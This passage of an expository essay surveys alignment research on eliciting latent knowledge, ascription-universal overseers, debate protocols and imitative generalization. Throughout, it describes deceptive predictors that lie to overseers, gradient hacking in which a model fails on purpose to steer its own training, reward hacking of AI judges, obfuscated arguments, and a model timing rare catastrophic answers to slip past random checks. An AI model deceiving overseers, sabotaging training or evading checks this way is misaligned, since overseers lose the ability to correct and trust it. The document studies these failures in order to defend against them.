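Christiano and colleagues' criteria for knowledge fit a false forecast badly. Under these criteria, the predictor's output should score much better in the real world than it would have if the reporter's wrong answer had been right. The predictor passes this test in the screen example because it forecasts the camera correctly by taking the theft into account. It fails in the service door example because the false video scores terribly against the real empty pedestal and would have scored well if the diamond had stayed. Christiano and colleagues did not intend these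 criteria as necessary conditions, so the case still counts if the breaker can find the knowledge somewhere else, such as in the reasoning that led the hypothesis to lie about this plan.

A second view treats preventing malign predictors as a separate problem, which the texts support only as a way of dividing up the work. ARC lists deceptive alignment as another application of anomaly detection, alongside ELK, and suggests making the method work for ELK before testing how far it extends. The two problems also differ in practice, because ELK has to give the right answer in unfamiliar situations, while for a deceptive model it may be enough to flag an unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. Neither point implies that an ELK solution could safely assume a benign predictor without a guarantee that the predictor is benign.

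The third view is that a full solution to ELK would expose a malign predictor, because the predictor knows about the manipulation. *Limits of asking ELK if models are deceptive* examines this possibility by assuming ELK is solved and considering what it could reveal about deception. The expectation that ELK techniques would carry over to deceptive policies is a weaker claim, because it concerns training methods rather than what a reporter could reveal about a predictor that is already malign.

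### Whether a direct translator would reveal the plan

In the simplest case, a direct translator would reveal enough for the owner to reject the plan. The malign hypothesis lies about the service door because it wants the thief to get the diamond, so it must represent the theft, and the direct translator would report that theft.

But the hypothesis may have a different goal. Suppose it is waiting for step 400 of the plan, which connects the vault's controller to the internet. It doesn't need to work out what happens to the diamond, because it can produce a reassuring video by copying yesterday's. It then contains no knowledge of a theft for the reporter to translate, just as the lazy predictor contained none.

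The owner could ask directly whether any part of the predictor is trying to mislead people, but an ELK solution might not cover that question. Christiano and colleagues chose questions such as whether the diamond is in the room, partly because these concern the outside world "rather than claims about what the AI is 'trying' to do". A reporter trained on such questions could meet their standard and still be unreliable about the predictor's intentions.

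The predictor may also have no plan for a direct translator to report until the critical moment, just as Xu's manipulative programs contain no instruction to turn. If the owner asked about an ordinary training example, the translator could truthfully answer that no part of the predictor is giving a false forecast. The owner would have to ask again for every new plan.

### Whose beliefs count

The definition of a direct translator refers to what the predictor knows, as if it had a single set of beliefs. Suppose a malign hypothesis has 90% of the weight and an honest one has 10%. For the service-door plan, the honest hypothesis gives a probability of 2% that the camera will show a diamond. The malign one privately agrees but outputs 99%. The mixture's forecast is

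0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.893.

The reporter will report that the diamond is probably safe if it treats each hypothesis's forecast as its belief, but that the diamond is almost certainly gone if it reads the hypotheses' actual beliefs. A direct translator should report the beliefs, so it has to distinguish what the malign hypothesis believes from what it outputs. Reweighting the hypotheses can't replace this step, because even if the honest one had half the weight, the forecast would still give the diamond about a 50% chance of being safe.

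The Alignment Research Center's contest results discuss a harmless version of this problem that involves no strategic behavior. A predictor may combine two ways of forecasting, for instance by averaging a method that tracks every cell in the Game of Life with one that tracks larger patterns. The direct translator then consists of two translators, one for each method. If the predictor introduces the second method at a low weight, the simplest reporter may translate the first and use a human simulator for the second. The same could happen if a malign hypothesis entered a predictor gradually. The reporter would translate the honest part correctly but, for the malign part, tell the owner what people would expect to hear.

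A cautious owner could translate each part separately and reject a plan if any part predicts a theft. Christiano and colleagues similarly advise heeding an alarm from even one reporter in a group. However, a hypothesis with very little weight could then block good plans because it was wrong about the diamond. The owner must also find the parts, which is easy for a Bayesian mixture and much harder for a neural network.

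The relevant knowledge might lie outside the predictor. In the discussion beneath *Is ELK enough?*, a commenter objected that an AI can't carry out a betrayal using information it doesn't have. The reply was that the planner, which proposes the actions, may know things that the predictor does not. The commenter agreed that a separate planner would be dangerous, and compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text. The commenter preferred a network in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation, so that the reporter can read nearly everything relevant. The essay's author concluded that its examples show how hard ELK is when the reporter has no access to the planner. Another participant asked why a planner would look for secretly bad plans if it just chose whichever plan the reporter approved. However, even a search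 with no harmful intent can find a plan whose dangers the predictor misses.

Even with access to every part, the owner would need a reporter that is not deceptive. A reply to *Limits of asking ELK if models are deceptive* argues that using ELK to find deceptive models is circular, because a solution to ELK already requires a way to train trustworthy reporters. That might be somewhat easier than training trustworthy predictors, since it involves only one type of model, but the commenter expects both to depend on the same insights. If a method worked for reporters, it would make more sense to use it on the predictor from the start. A reporter could still help check a model that someone else trained. It could also help for a while if deception appeared in predictors before reporters, although people would soon need another reporter to check the first. Even a long chain of reporters would only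 test for deceptive predictors, without providing a way to train an honest one.

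## Overseers that know whatever the predictor knows

A chain of reporters needs at least one trustworthy link. Before ARC posed ELK, Paul Christiano looked for one in the overseer, the person or system that rewards a model during training. A model could not gain by deceiving an overseer that knew everything the model knew, because the overseer would also know about the deception.

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still lack facts that the model knows and the overseer needs to judge its work. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an early statement of the problem, describes a strong agent that rewards a weak one according to how good the weak one's actions look. The weak agent has a reason to do its best only if it cannot predict where the strong agent's estimates will be wrong. Christiano's example was a model that has to write an original story and copies one from an obscure book. The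 model knows which book it used, but finding the original could require the overseer to search every book in print, so an overseer with far better literary judgment might still reward the copy.

Suppose such an overseer rewards each action according to how good it thinks the action is. If the model picks one action over another because it gets more reward, the overseer must think that action is better, and so must anyone who trusts the overseer's judgment over the model's. This argument for safety assumes that the model is still trying to get reward, so it gives little assurance about a model that behaves well in training and differently afterwards.

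### A definition of knowing at least as much

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tries to define this kind of overseer. Let C be any computation, such as a predictor, and let A be a system that answers questions. People can easily find out what A believes by asking it. But C may not use language, or may lie, so Christiano allows every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects a certain line to favor black. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one could infer that it knows the number is prime. One could also ascribe beliefs to a single part of C.

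The definition then compares two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third party, say the owner of the vault. Write 𝔼 for the owner's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to C. The overseer's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

A nice property is roughly one that is simple to state and that someone could confirm from approximate values of finitely many of the two parties' estimates. In words, the owner's best guess about X remains the overseer's answer, whatever the owner learns about what the overseer and C believe.

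The condition can fail, as it does in the service-door example, where a malign and an honest hypothesis together forecast a diamond with probability 0.893. Let X be 1 if the real camera will show a diamond and 0 otherwise. An overseer who relies on the forecast answers 0.893. The owner then learns that the malign hypothesis privately gives a diamond a 2% chance and wants the thief to succeed. The left side of the equation drops to about 0.02 while the right side stays at 0.893, so this overseer does not dominate the mixture. An overseer who had worked out what both hypotheses believe would have answered 0.02 from the start, and the owner would have no reason to disagree after learning the forecast and the private belief.

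The overseer does not have to match lucky guesses. A hypothesis that assigns 2% to every plan would also be right about the service door, but the owner would have no reason to trust it.

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computations are always larger. Christiano therefore writes A[C] for an overseer whose resources depend on a computation C, and which is ideally only slightly more powerful than C. The family A[·] is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. In an idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, but a practical version can also use C as a hint, for instance by sharing a network's weights and activations throughout training.

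The guarantee concerns what the owner should expect, which may differ from what happens. The discussion of the definition uses the example of a computation C that proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If C has good reason to think the backdoor will work, A[C] knows about it. But C might still succeed by relying on an assumption that A[C] considered silly and that turned out to be right. Training searches through a great many computations, so it could find one that gets lucky in this way. Christiano's remedy is to let C stand for the whole process, including the search.

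### A model that interferes with its own training

The most demanding test for such an overseer is gradient hacking. In *Gradient hacking*, Evan Hubinger uses the term for a model deliberately acting so that gradient descent will change it in a particular way. The model might make itself brittle, so that any change to its goal would ruin its performance. Gradient descent would then leave the goal intact.

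*Mundane solutions to exotic problems* starts from ordinary training, where the loss depends only on how good the model's decisions are. Such training can fail even if the developers judge every decision perfectly. Suppose gradient descent would have to pass through parameters θ to reach much better parameters θ*. A model that knows this can behave badly whenever its parameters are θ. With invented numbers, the losses might be:

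| Parameters | What the model does | Loss from behavior alone | Loss from an informed overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Performs well, with a hidden goal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| θ, on the way to better ones | Fails on purpose | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| θ* | Performs well, without the hidden goal | 0.10 | 0.10 |

θ looks like a mistake when judged by its behavior, so training stays where it is. Christiano would instead get the loss by asking a question-answering system, "What should the loss be for the current parameters?" Its answer would usually match the ordinary loss. But the model can sabotage training only if it knows that θ leads to θ*, and a question-answering system that also knew this would give θ a low loss so that training could pass through.

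The overseer in this scheme makes the sabotage fail but does not penalize it. When a reader took the proposal to mean that gradient hacking would incur a high loss, Christiano corrected this and said it was less clear to him that the approach could also penalize the attempt. A penalty would also make the model less likely to try again, but the overseer would need to distinguish sabotage from honest failure. An overseer with the model's knowledge could presumably do this.

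This argument depends on a premise Christiano calls epistemic competitiveness, that the question-answering system reflects everything the model knows throughout training. If the premise holds, developers need no special defense against gradient hacking, because the overseer will know whatever a model capable of it knows. If the premise is false, the overseer sees a model failing at θ and assigns a high loss. The argument therefore reduces gradient hacking to a problem very close to ELK, which is useful if ELK is solvable but gives no reason to think that it is.

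Christiano applies the same reasoning to plans that take generations. For example, if people had no microscopes, an AI that understood microbes could build up power in the microscopic world for a century before anything visible went wrong. To plan this, the AI must be able to forecast that far ahead, so a question-answering system that generalizes equally well could warn people now.

Christiano doubted that a model's knowledge of its own parameters would be harder to draw out than its knowledge of microbes, because both come from learning to get a low training loss and then doing a lot of computation. He acknowledged that a model's knowledge of its parameters might still need its own solution, and he expected the final algorithm to look quite different.

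Some evidence suggests that gradient hacking is difficult. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports failed attempts to construct toy gradient hackers by hand, but acknowledges that a lack of ingenuity might explain the failures. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* ranks gradient hacking as less likely than a model gaming its training or being deceptively aligned, based partly on conversations with Christiano. Neither source measures what a much more capable model could do, and a worst-case method must still account for gradient hacking.

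### Whether computations have beliefs to match

Christiano calls ascribing beliefs the most informal step in his definition. One commenter objected that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how rational it is. For example, the same moves could come from a chess program trying to win or from one trying to lose but bad at it. On this view, the interpreter decides what the program believes.

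Christiano replied that the overseer has to compete with all reasonable interpretations, so nobody needs to find the correct one. Someone could credit an adding machine with beliefs about which operations please God, but this would not make the machine harder to dominate, since it does no work that makes those beliefs accurate. This argument handles silly interpretations, but it helps less when an interpretation supplies the knowledge itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything also answers "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and whoever credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied the mathematics. Christiano excludes procedures that do the "hard work" themselves, but he gives only examples to show which procedures those are.

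In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger describes a system that could pass the test and still be dangerous. If an AI that deceives its programmers were replaced with a lookup table that gives the same outputs, inspecting the table would reveal no hidden beliefs, because the table does no reasoning. Nobody expects a real AI to be a giant table, but training could produce something similar, particularly when a powerful system trains a smaller one to imitate it. The deceptive reasoning would then have taken place in the larger system. Hubinger proposes ascribing beliefs to whatever produced an AI as well as to the AI itself, which fits Christiano's suggestion of letting C cover the whole training process. Extending the test this way makes a practical guarantee much harder, because fully understanding the finished network would no longer be enough.

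Timing causes a similar gap, as it did for the direct translator. If the model in the bank example makes its plan only when it sees the two prime factors, an overseer who knows what the model knows now learns nothing alarming. Christiano suggested testing such models on descriptions of situations nobody can produce, such as "you have just seen the factors." This requires tools for working out how a network would respond to a description it has never received as input.

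The definition is also too strict in requiring the overseer to know every fact that the owner knows. If the owner has just thought of a random number, the overseer cannot know it, and the owner would be foolish to prefer the overseer's guess, so the equation fails for that number. Christiano accepted this as a defect. He hoped that a better definition would rest on justified belief instead of one person's viewpoint, but saw no promising way to define that.

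### Building the overseer from weaker parts

Even with a perfect definition, an overseer would still have to be built. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that overseeing systems less capable than people is comparatively easy, because a person can read a transcript and find out whether something went wrong. People have no such ground truth for more capable systems. Christiano's candidates therefore combine many limited judgments. One is a tree of people who each answer a question by passing parts of it to others, and another is a debate between AI systems with a human judge. He thought none of his practical versions was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

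One of his hard cases is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row and column stands for a property of the world, and each entry is the probability that two of these properties hold together. The program considers only tables that satisfy certain rules of probability, picks the one with the largest determinant, and reads its forecast off one corner. If the forecasts keep coming true, the rest of the table is probably accurate too, but nobody has labeled the rows with the properties they stand for.

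An overseer would have to search for labels. Christiano hoped that a careful Bayesian would settle on the right ones because they explain both why the program imposes those rules and why its forecasts succeed. He called the discussion speculative. The overseer still couldn't tell from a good forecasting record whether a hypothesis was malign.

The second candidate is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person judges which agent gave more true, useful information. The hope was that the agents would break a complicated argument down to a single disagreement that the judge could check. If both agents had unlimited computing power, a judge could in theory decide questions whose full arguments are exponentially long.

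### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the idea with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They fixed several problems. For example, a dishonest debater could use a vague word early on and choose its meaning later, so the researchers let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that word. The remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where.

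They give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "A implies F." Exactly one of these is false. To defend "A," the debater picks another such statement B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A." If A is true, both new claims are true, and if A is false, exactly one of them is. Doing the same for "A implies F" gives four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false, and an honest opponent who picks a claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

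The judge cannot distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the ends of the branches, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to ask.

This matters for universality because a model may know things without an argument for them. After a million simulated robberies, the vault's predictor might recognize a dangerous plan by its general pattern, much as an experienced physicist senses that a calculation is going wrong. If a dishonest debater then offers a thousand-step proof that the plan is safe, the honest one can only reply that there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that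 the debaters have the resources to check, or that stay correct unless many steps fail. They looked to other methods for knowledge that a model learns from patterns in data, such as having assisted humans evaluate large bodies of background knowledge.

Writing out the whole argument would expose the flaw to a checker, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

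### Giving the burden of finding the flaw to the other side

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change which debater has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer by splitting it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and human judgment settles the last one. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the right direction.

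Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error is at most 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

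Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can keep these gains small with a limited amount of extra computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because if each is wrong 10% of the time and never two at once, one is always wrong and the conclusion always fails. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

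The bound on the estimator's size can still be very large. With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. The estimator's allowed error η must be smaller than this for the reward to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. The bound grows with 1/η², which is more than 16 million here. It also grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims, so each extra subclaim multiplies it by at least eight.

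The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An owner could accept this by refusing every plan that nobody can show to be safe, though this would lose some good plans. But an overseer that cannot confirm one of the predictor's true beliefs does not know everything the predictor knows, so the protocol offers a form of safety without ascription universality.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of oversight. Someone replied with two possible reasons. Obfuscation might always have mainly threatened the honest side's ability to win, and under the new protocol that side can win only with stable arguments. Or the estimators in the proof might need too much compute to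 matter in practice.

### Debates between language models

Experiments with language models give some support to debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics, with another language model as the judge that gave rewards. When they trained a single model directly, the judge's rewards kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and fell as the model learned to exploit the judge. With debate, accuracy rose along with the rewards. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (July 2026) also found that training on debates made proposed answers more accurate, but the models still exploited the judge to some extent.

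Whether the back-and-forth of debate produces the benefit is less clear. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) covers debates between stronger models, judged by weaker ones, on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. Where selecting the most persuasive answers led to exploitation of the judge, more rounds of debate reduced it. But improving the critic along with the proposer had no measurable advantage over improving the proposer alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) found that judges did just as well when they saw only a solution and the critic's opening speech as when they also saw rebuttals.

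These results may reflect the choice of tasks more than the merits of debate. Researchers choose tasks whose answers they can check, where a critic can point to a wrong line of code in an opening speech and doesn't need to search a tree of a thousand claims. Obfuscated arguments are dangerous when no short criticism exists. The theory also relies on both sides adapting to each other, which a fixed critic does not do.

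In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of the prover-estimator protocol, using reinforcement learning to train language models on long-context reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

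## Replacing the learned prior with a human one

Debate works best for knowledge that comes with an argument, but a predictor trained on a million simulated robberies may recognize a dangerous plan without having an argument that it is dangerous. *Learning the prior* (Paul Christiano, 2020) proposed another way to give people such knowledge. Developers would search for background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict past data, and people would then use it to answer the questions that matter. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Beth Barnes, 2021) gave the method its current name and a simpler explanation. The method is aimed at malign hypotheses as well as hidden knowledge, because it tries to replace the prior that favours those hypotheses.

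### A prior with room for a better one inside it

In a companion post, Christiano explained that the reason for replacing the prior was his worry about hypotheses that do well because they contain a better prior than the predictor's own. He imagined a clumsy programming language in which every character has to appear ten times in a row. If the right explanation of some data takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language, it would take 10,000 in the clumsy one. But if an interpreter for the ordinary language takes 200 characters, or 2,000 with the repetition, a program could start with the interpreter and continue in the ordinary language, for a total of 3,000. This indirect explanation is much shorter, so it gets far more weight.

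A reasoning agent can serve as the interpreter. Before seeing any data, an agent can set aside most possible programs by considering only worlds in which it exists and its choices matter. A predictor with a crude prior may therefore give most of its weight to hypotheses that contain agents with good priors. Such an agent might predict well only while somebody can check its predictions. Christiano also feared a milder failure, in which the agent is trying to predict well but its idea of a good prediction doesn't carry over to some questions people care about.

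He had tried to find ways to work around the wrong prior, but by 2020 he preferred to give the system the right one from the start. No network will have an ideal prior, so he asked only that the prior be as good as the learning process allows, because an agent inside the system would then have no advantage to exploit.

### Scoring background knowledge

Let D be a large set of question-answer pairs (x, y), such as forecasting questions from the last few years and their answers. Let D* be the set of questions we want to answer, such as forecasting questions about the coming years, which have no answers yet and may differ from those in D. The usual approach is to fit a network to D and run it on D*. Its answers on D* depend on the inductive biases of its architecture and training.

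If D were small, someone could read it, learn its lessons and answer the questions in D* directly. With too many questions for one person, a network could learn to imitate the person's answers to a random sample of them. Christiano's method is for the case where D has billions of examples and people have time for only a few pages of background reading. Call those pages z. The method looks for the z that maximizes

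log Prior_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

Prior_H(z) is how probable people find z before looking at the data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to answer y if they took everything in z as true. Each of these judgments requires them to consider at most one example.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) derives this formula from Bayes' rule. Someone who could read all of D would multiply their prior for each z by the probability of all the answers given z. If the answers are independent given z, taking logarithms turns the product into the sum above. z* is the background knowledge this person would then find most probable. Christiano also wanted z to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for how fast a disease spreads.

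People can't judge billions of examples for every candidate z, so networks have to stand in for them. Barnes describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. People judge how plausible some candidates for z are, and how likely various answers are if a given z is true. Two networks learn to imitate these judgements. In practice people would compare two candidates or two answers, which is easier than putting a number on each.
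2. A search looks for the z with the highest score, using the two networks in place of people.
3. As the search reaches new candidates, people judge those as well, and the networks retrain on the new judgements.
4. People use z* to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A fast model learns to imitate their answers and handles the rest.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the proposal, worried that an imitating network might raise the score by learning facts about D. Christiano replied that the network would gain nothing by this, because it is trained to match people's answers, not to be right about D. A fact can improve the score only if it is in z, where people can use it.

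### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with people who know dogs in general but can't identify the breeds. In D every husky is on snow, while in D* some are on grass. Suppose D has 1,000 photos, 100 of them huskies, and no other dog in D is on snow. Two candidates for z fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other is that a photo shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white.

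Suppose both rules give each photo's correct label a probability of 0.99. Each rule's fit to D is then 1,000 × log₂ 0.99, or about −14.5 bits. The priors below are invented.

| Rule | Fit to D | Network's prior | Network's total | Human prior | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | −14.5 | −40 | −54.5 | −10 | −24.5 |
| White lower half | −14.5 | −20 | −34.5 | −30 | −44.5 |

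The network's prior favors the white rule by 20 bits, or about a million to one, because white pixels are easy to detect. The human prior favors the wolf rule by the same margin, because people expect a breed's name to depend on the dog. If D* contains 50 huskies on grass, the network will probably mislabel all 50, while someone who reads the wolf rule and looks at the photos will probably label them correctly.

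Four huskies on grass in D would also have overturned the network's preference, since each would favour the wolf rule by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits. The human prior matters where D doesn't decide between hypotheses, as with an honest hypothesis and a malign one that has forecast everything correctly so far.

The example is artificial, as Barnes says, because dog owners could write the labellers a guide. The method is for subjects where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from examples.

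### Why a malign hypothesis should lose

In the SmartVault, one candidate for z might be the claim that a camera records whatever is in front of it unless someone interferes. Another might be that the video comes from a distant civilization that copies the camera faithfully until a false image would suit it. Both fit the past video. The second might be the shorter program, which a universal prior would favor, but this method uses a human prior, and most people would find the second claim absurd.

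A malign hypothesis is also harder to conceal. Inside a network, it can affect forecasts without anyone knowing it exists. Here it would have to be part of z, which only informs the people who use it. If z contained an instruction to trust the civilization's images, the owner could see it.

This defence assumes that human beliefs are not open to the same manipulation. Matolcsi's honest predictor went wrong because it thought it was probably in a simulation, and some people think they are in one too. When readers raised this, Christiano said that by a simple count most people like us are probably in simulations, though he was unsure whether that held under a more realistic weighting. He admitted that the simulation argument confused his intuition that the right prior would rule such hypotheses out. A human prior should help against civilizations that gain their weight from a quirk of programming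 languages, but less clearly against an argument that a thoughtful person might accept.

### Checking the fast model

The fast model that answers questions from D* has the same prior as any ordinary network, and one reader of Christiano's post asked whether this only moved the problem back a step. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many random questions from D* as they like, and that networks do well when their training questions come from the same source as the ones they will face. People use what was learned from D to answer a sample of questions from D*, and the network only has to generalize from those answers to other questions in D*.

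Evan Hubinger, in a response to the post, doubted that the two sets of questions could ever be quite the same, because a deceptive model might still notice some sign that training was over, such as the factoring of a famous large number. He thought the real benefit was that people with access to z can work out what the answer to any question in D* should have been and compare it with the model's. If developers check a random sample of answers while the model is in use, they get a fair estimate of its average performance, even if its training data came from somewhere else. They can't do this for a network that generalizes from D to D*, because they have nothing to compare its answers with.

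Rohin Shah objected that testing a model on random samples is already standard practice. He and Hubinger eventually largely agreed that a model performs well when the test questions match its training questions, and that the test is trustworthy when its questions match those the model meets in use. They still disagreed about Hubinger's proposed shortcut of having people read the model's justification for an answer instead of working out their own. Shah pointed out that this relies on people being convinced only of true things, and Hubinger replied that debate relies on the same assumption.

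Random checks put an upper limit on the error rate. If people check 1,000 random answers and find nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 0.3%. Daniel Kokotajlo described a model that could stay within such a limit and still cause a catastrophe. It learns from N human answers, then answers 10N questions. It gives a catastrophic answer to each question with a probability of 1 in 10N, both during and after training, so it doesn't need to detect when training ends. With N = 10,000, it has about a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe during training and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards.

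Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only average quality and that developers would need something else to handle rare failures. But he argued that without z they would be "not even in the game", because nobody could tell a good answer from a bad one however hard they searched for failures. He also expected an image classifier built this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool it, because a random sample would be unlikely to contain any.

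The limit that Friedl and colleagues proved for training on feedback about behaviour seems to apply to this last step too, because the fast model trains on such feedback. A good z makes the feedback correct in many more situations, but it can't rule out a model that imitates people in pursuit of some other goal.

### Finding a safe prior with an unsafe one

Networks also help to find z*. A reader called Chantiel asked how anyone could use a prior that might be malign to learn one that was known not to be. An agent that could influence the search would want it to return a z that looked safe but let the agent regain influence at the decisive moment. Chantiel could think of only two solutions. The learner might be too weak to produce such a z, or people might have tools good enough to verify the finished prior, though the agent would try to fool those as well.

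I think this objection is more serious than the one about the fast model. Developers can compare the imitating networks with real people on any candidate the search has reached, so they will catch a network that usually misreports human judgement. But the search goes through an enormous number of candidates and keeps the one the networks rate highest, so if they badly overrate even one, the search will probably keep it. Retraining on fresh judgements corrects the error only if people can judge the candidate themselves.

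### Knowledge that is too large to read

People who have only read z may not forecast as well as a network fitted to D directly, because a few pages can't hold what a large network learns from billions of examples. They would also forecast worse than people who had practised on D for years. Christiano wanted them to do at least as well as the network, because otherwise developers would have a reason to use the network instead.

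Christiano's first answer was to let z grow into something like a library. People would use it with the help of debate or other AI assistants, which would find the few passages relevant to each question. If the library was too large to write down, another model could represent it, for instance by producing the i-th word on request. He preferred a version in which the model breaks a complicated idea into slightly simpler ones, then keeps breaking those down until a person can read the result.

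About a year later he had largely moved away from this idea, partly because of obfuscated arguments. He expected z to look rather like the network's parameters and to be about the same size, since the parameters are already a compressed version of D. The task now seemed very hard to him, and he thought it might in some sense only restate the original problem.

Barnes considers a z of this kind, made up of a neural network and notes on what its parts do. For example, the notes might describe neuron 327 as detecting a dog's ears and the last neuron as detecting a husky. People could then label photos easily by running the network and reading off the result. Barnes illustrates the advantage over text by imagining a blind person doing the task. A purely written z would have to explain how to find edges and shapes by arithmetic on individual pixels, whereas with the annotated network the person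 only has to know that the detectors for ears and a fluffy coat have fired.

But the notes may be wrong. A note could label the snow detector as a husky detector and fit D just as well. Barnes relies on the human prior to catch this. A person who sees that snow makes the supposed husky detector fire, with no contribution from ears or tail, can judge the note implausible. It is unclear what notes would let people make such judgments about a network that predicts how proteins fold.

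This makes the method similar to Microscope AI, a proposal to train a network, study what it has learned and use only the resulting knowledge, without running the network to make decisions. Barnes describes imitative generalization as searching directly for the understandable version of that knowledge, which Microscope AI would extract after training. Both fail if no understandable version exists. A team at OpenAI learned a lot about dog breeds by looking at visualizations of an image network's neurons, which is somewhat encouraging, but people are unusually good at vision.

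The search is also harder than ordinary training because text has no gradient to follow. Christiano suggested having people propose and modify candidates, training a model to imitate their proposals, and searching among the candidates that model can produce. He considered these hard but concrete machine learning problems, and was fairly optimistic about them.

### Judging the whole of it

A large z is harder to judge than to use, because a person has to take account of all of it to say how plausible it is. To label one photo, they need only the passages about dogs that look like the one in the picture.

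*Notes on Learning the Prior* works through the difficulty, following a 2022 discussion by Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. If z consists of many statements, its prior is the probability that all of them are true. For 1,000 independent statements, each 99.9% likely, that probability is about 37%. For 10,000 it is about 0.005%. If the statements are either all true or all false, it stays at 99.9% however many there are. A single statement that is certainly false brings it to zero. The prior therefore depends on how the statements are related, and no one can hold thousands of them in mind at once.

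Irving gave a reason to doubt that each statement depends on only a few others. When a model generates text from points in a continuous space, small steps between points can turn a sentence about huskies looking like wolves into one about ripe tomatoes being red. Each sentence along the way is closely related to its neighbours, even though the first and last are unrelated, so there is no natural place to divide the statements into small groups.

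Another hope is that people could judge small groups of statements and calculate the rest. The *Notes* refute a simple version of this using a four-sided die. For the claims "the roll is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4", the probability that any given two are both true is 1/4, and so is the probability that all three are true. If the third claim is instead "it is 2 or 3", the probability for any two is still 1/4, but all three can never be true together. Someone who checks only pairs can't tell these cases apart. Larger examples create the same problem for people who check groups of three or of a hundred.

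A z that is false as a whole but looks sound wherever people check would score better than it deserves. The search can find one without any intention to deceive, just by keeping whatever scores well. Irving and Shah thought researchers might be able to learn which patterns of dependence allow such mistakes, and then either keep them out of debates about z or show that they always have a simple rebuttal.

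The size of D makes this worse. Suppose D has a million examples, and one candidate improves people's forecasts by a thousandth of a bit on each. That adds 1,000 bits to its score, enough to offset a prior under which it is 2^1000 times less plausible than its rival. The human prior therefore matters only when choosing between candidates that predict almost equally well. If an incomprehensible z predicts slightly better than the best one people can understand, it scores higher. Developers could give the prior more weight, but the predictions would be worse, and the method would lose the competitiveness that Christiano wanted.

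### When the best model contains no diamond

In 2020 Christiano thought the method might remove one of the largest remaining conceptual obstacles to debate and similar schemes. By the end of 2021 he and colleagues had found a case in which it fails even if all the technical difficulties are solved.

Here z is a change to the Bayes net that people use to understand the vault. In the best case, the change adds something they didn't know, such as how transistors can corrupt the camera's memory, without changing the variables for the diamond and the robber. A person with the new net could recognize an attack that no human had thought of and label it correctly in a reporter's training data.

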